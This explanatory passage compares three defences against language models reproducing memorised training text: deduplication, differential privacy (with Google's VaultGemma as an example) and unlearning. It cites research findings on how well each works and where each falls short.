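Removing duplicates from the training data has the best-measured benefit for the effort it takes. Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2021 that it made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so the main drawback was the computing needed to find the duplicates. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the data, models generated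 it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. But it is hard to find every quotation and altered copy of a popular book, and models may still reproduce some passages that appear only once.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. The strength of the guarantee is measured by ε (epsilon), with smaller values meaning more privacy. In September 2025 Google published VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights and an ε of at most 2. This means that adding or removing one stretch of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of any result by a factor of no more than e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but by its own assessment the model performed only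 about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee is also weaker for information that appears in many places, because it covers each stretch of text separately.

Unlearning aims to remove particular material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft used about one hour on a graphics processor to make a small Llama 2 model appear to forget Harry Potter, with little effect on its standard test scores. Training the original had taken more than 184,000 such hours. But a model can still hold material it appears to have forgotten. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after they were compressed to four bits per weight. Even perfect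 unlearning would remove the material only from the developer's own copy and future releases.
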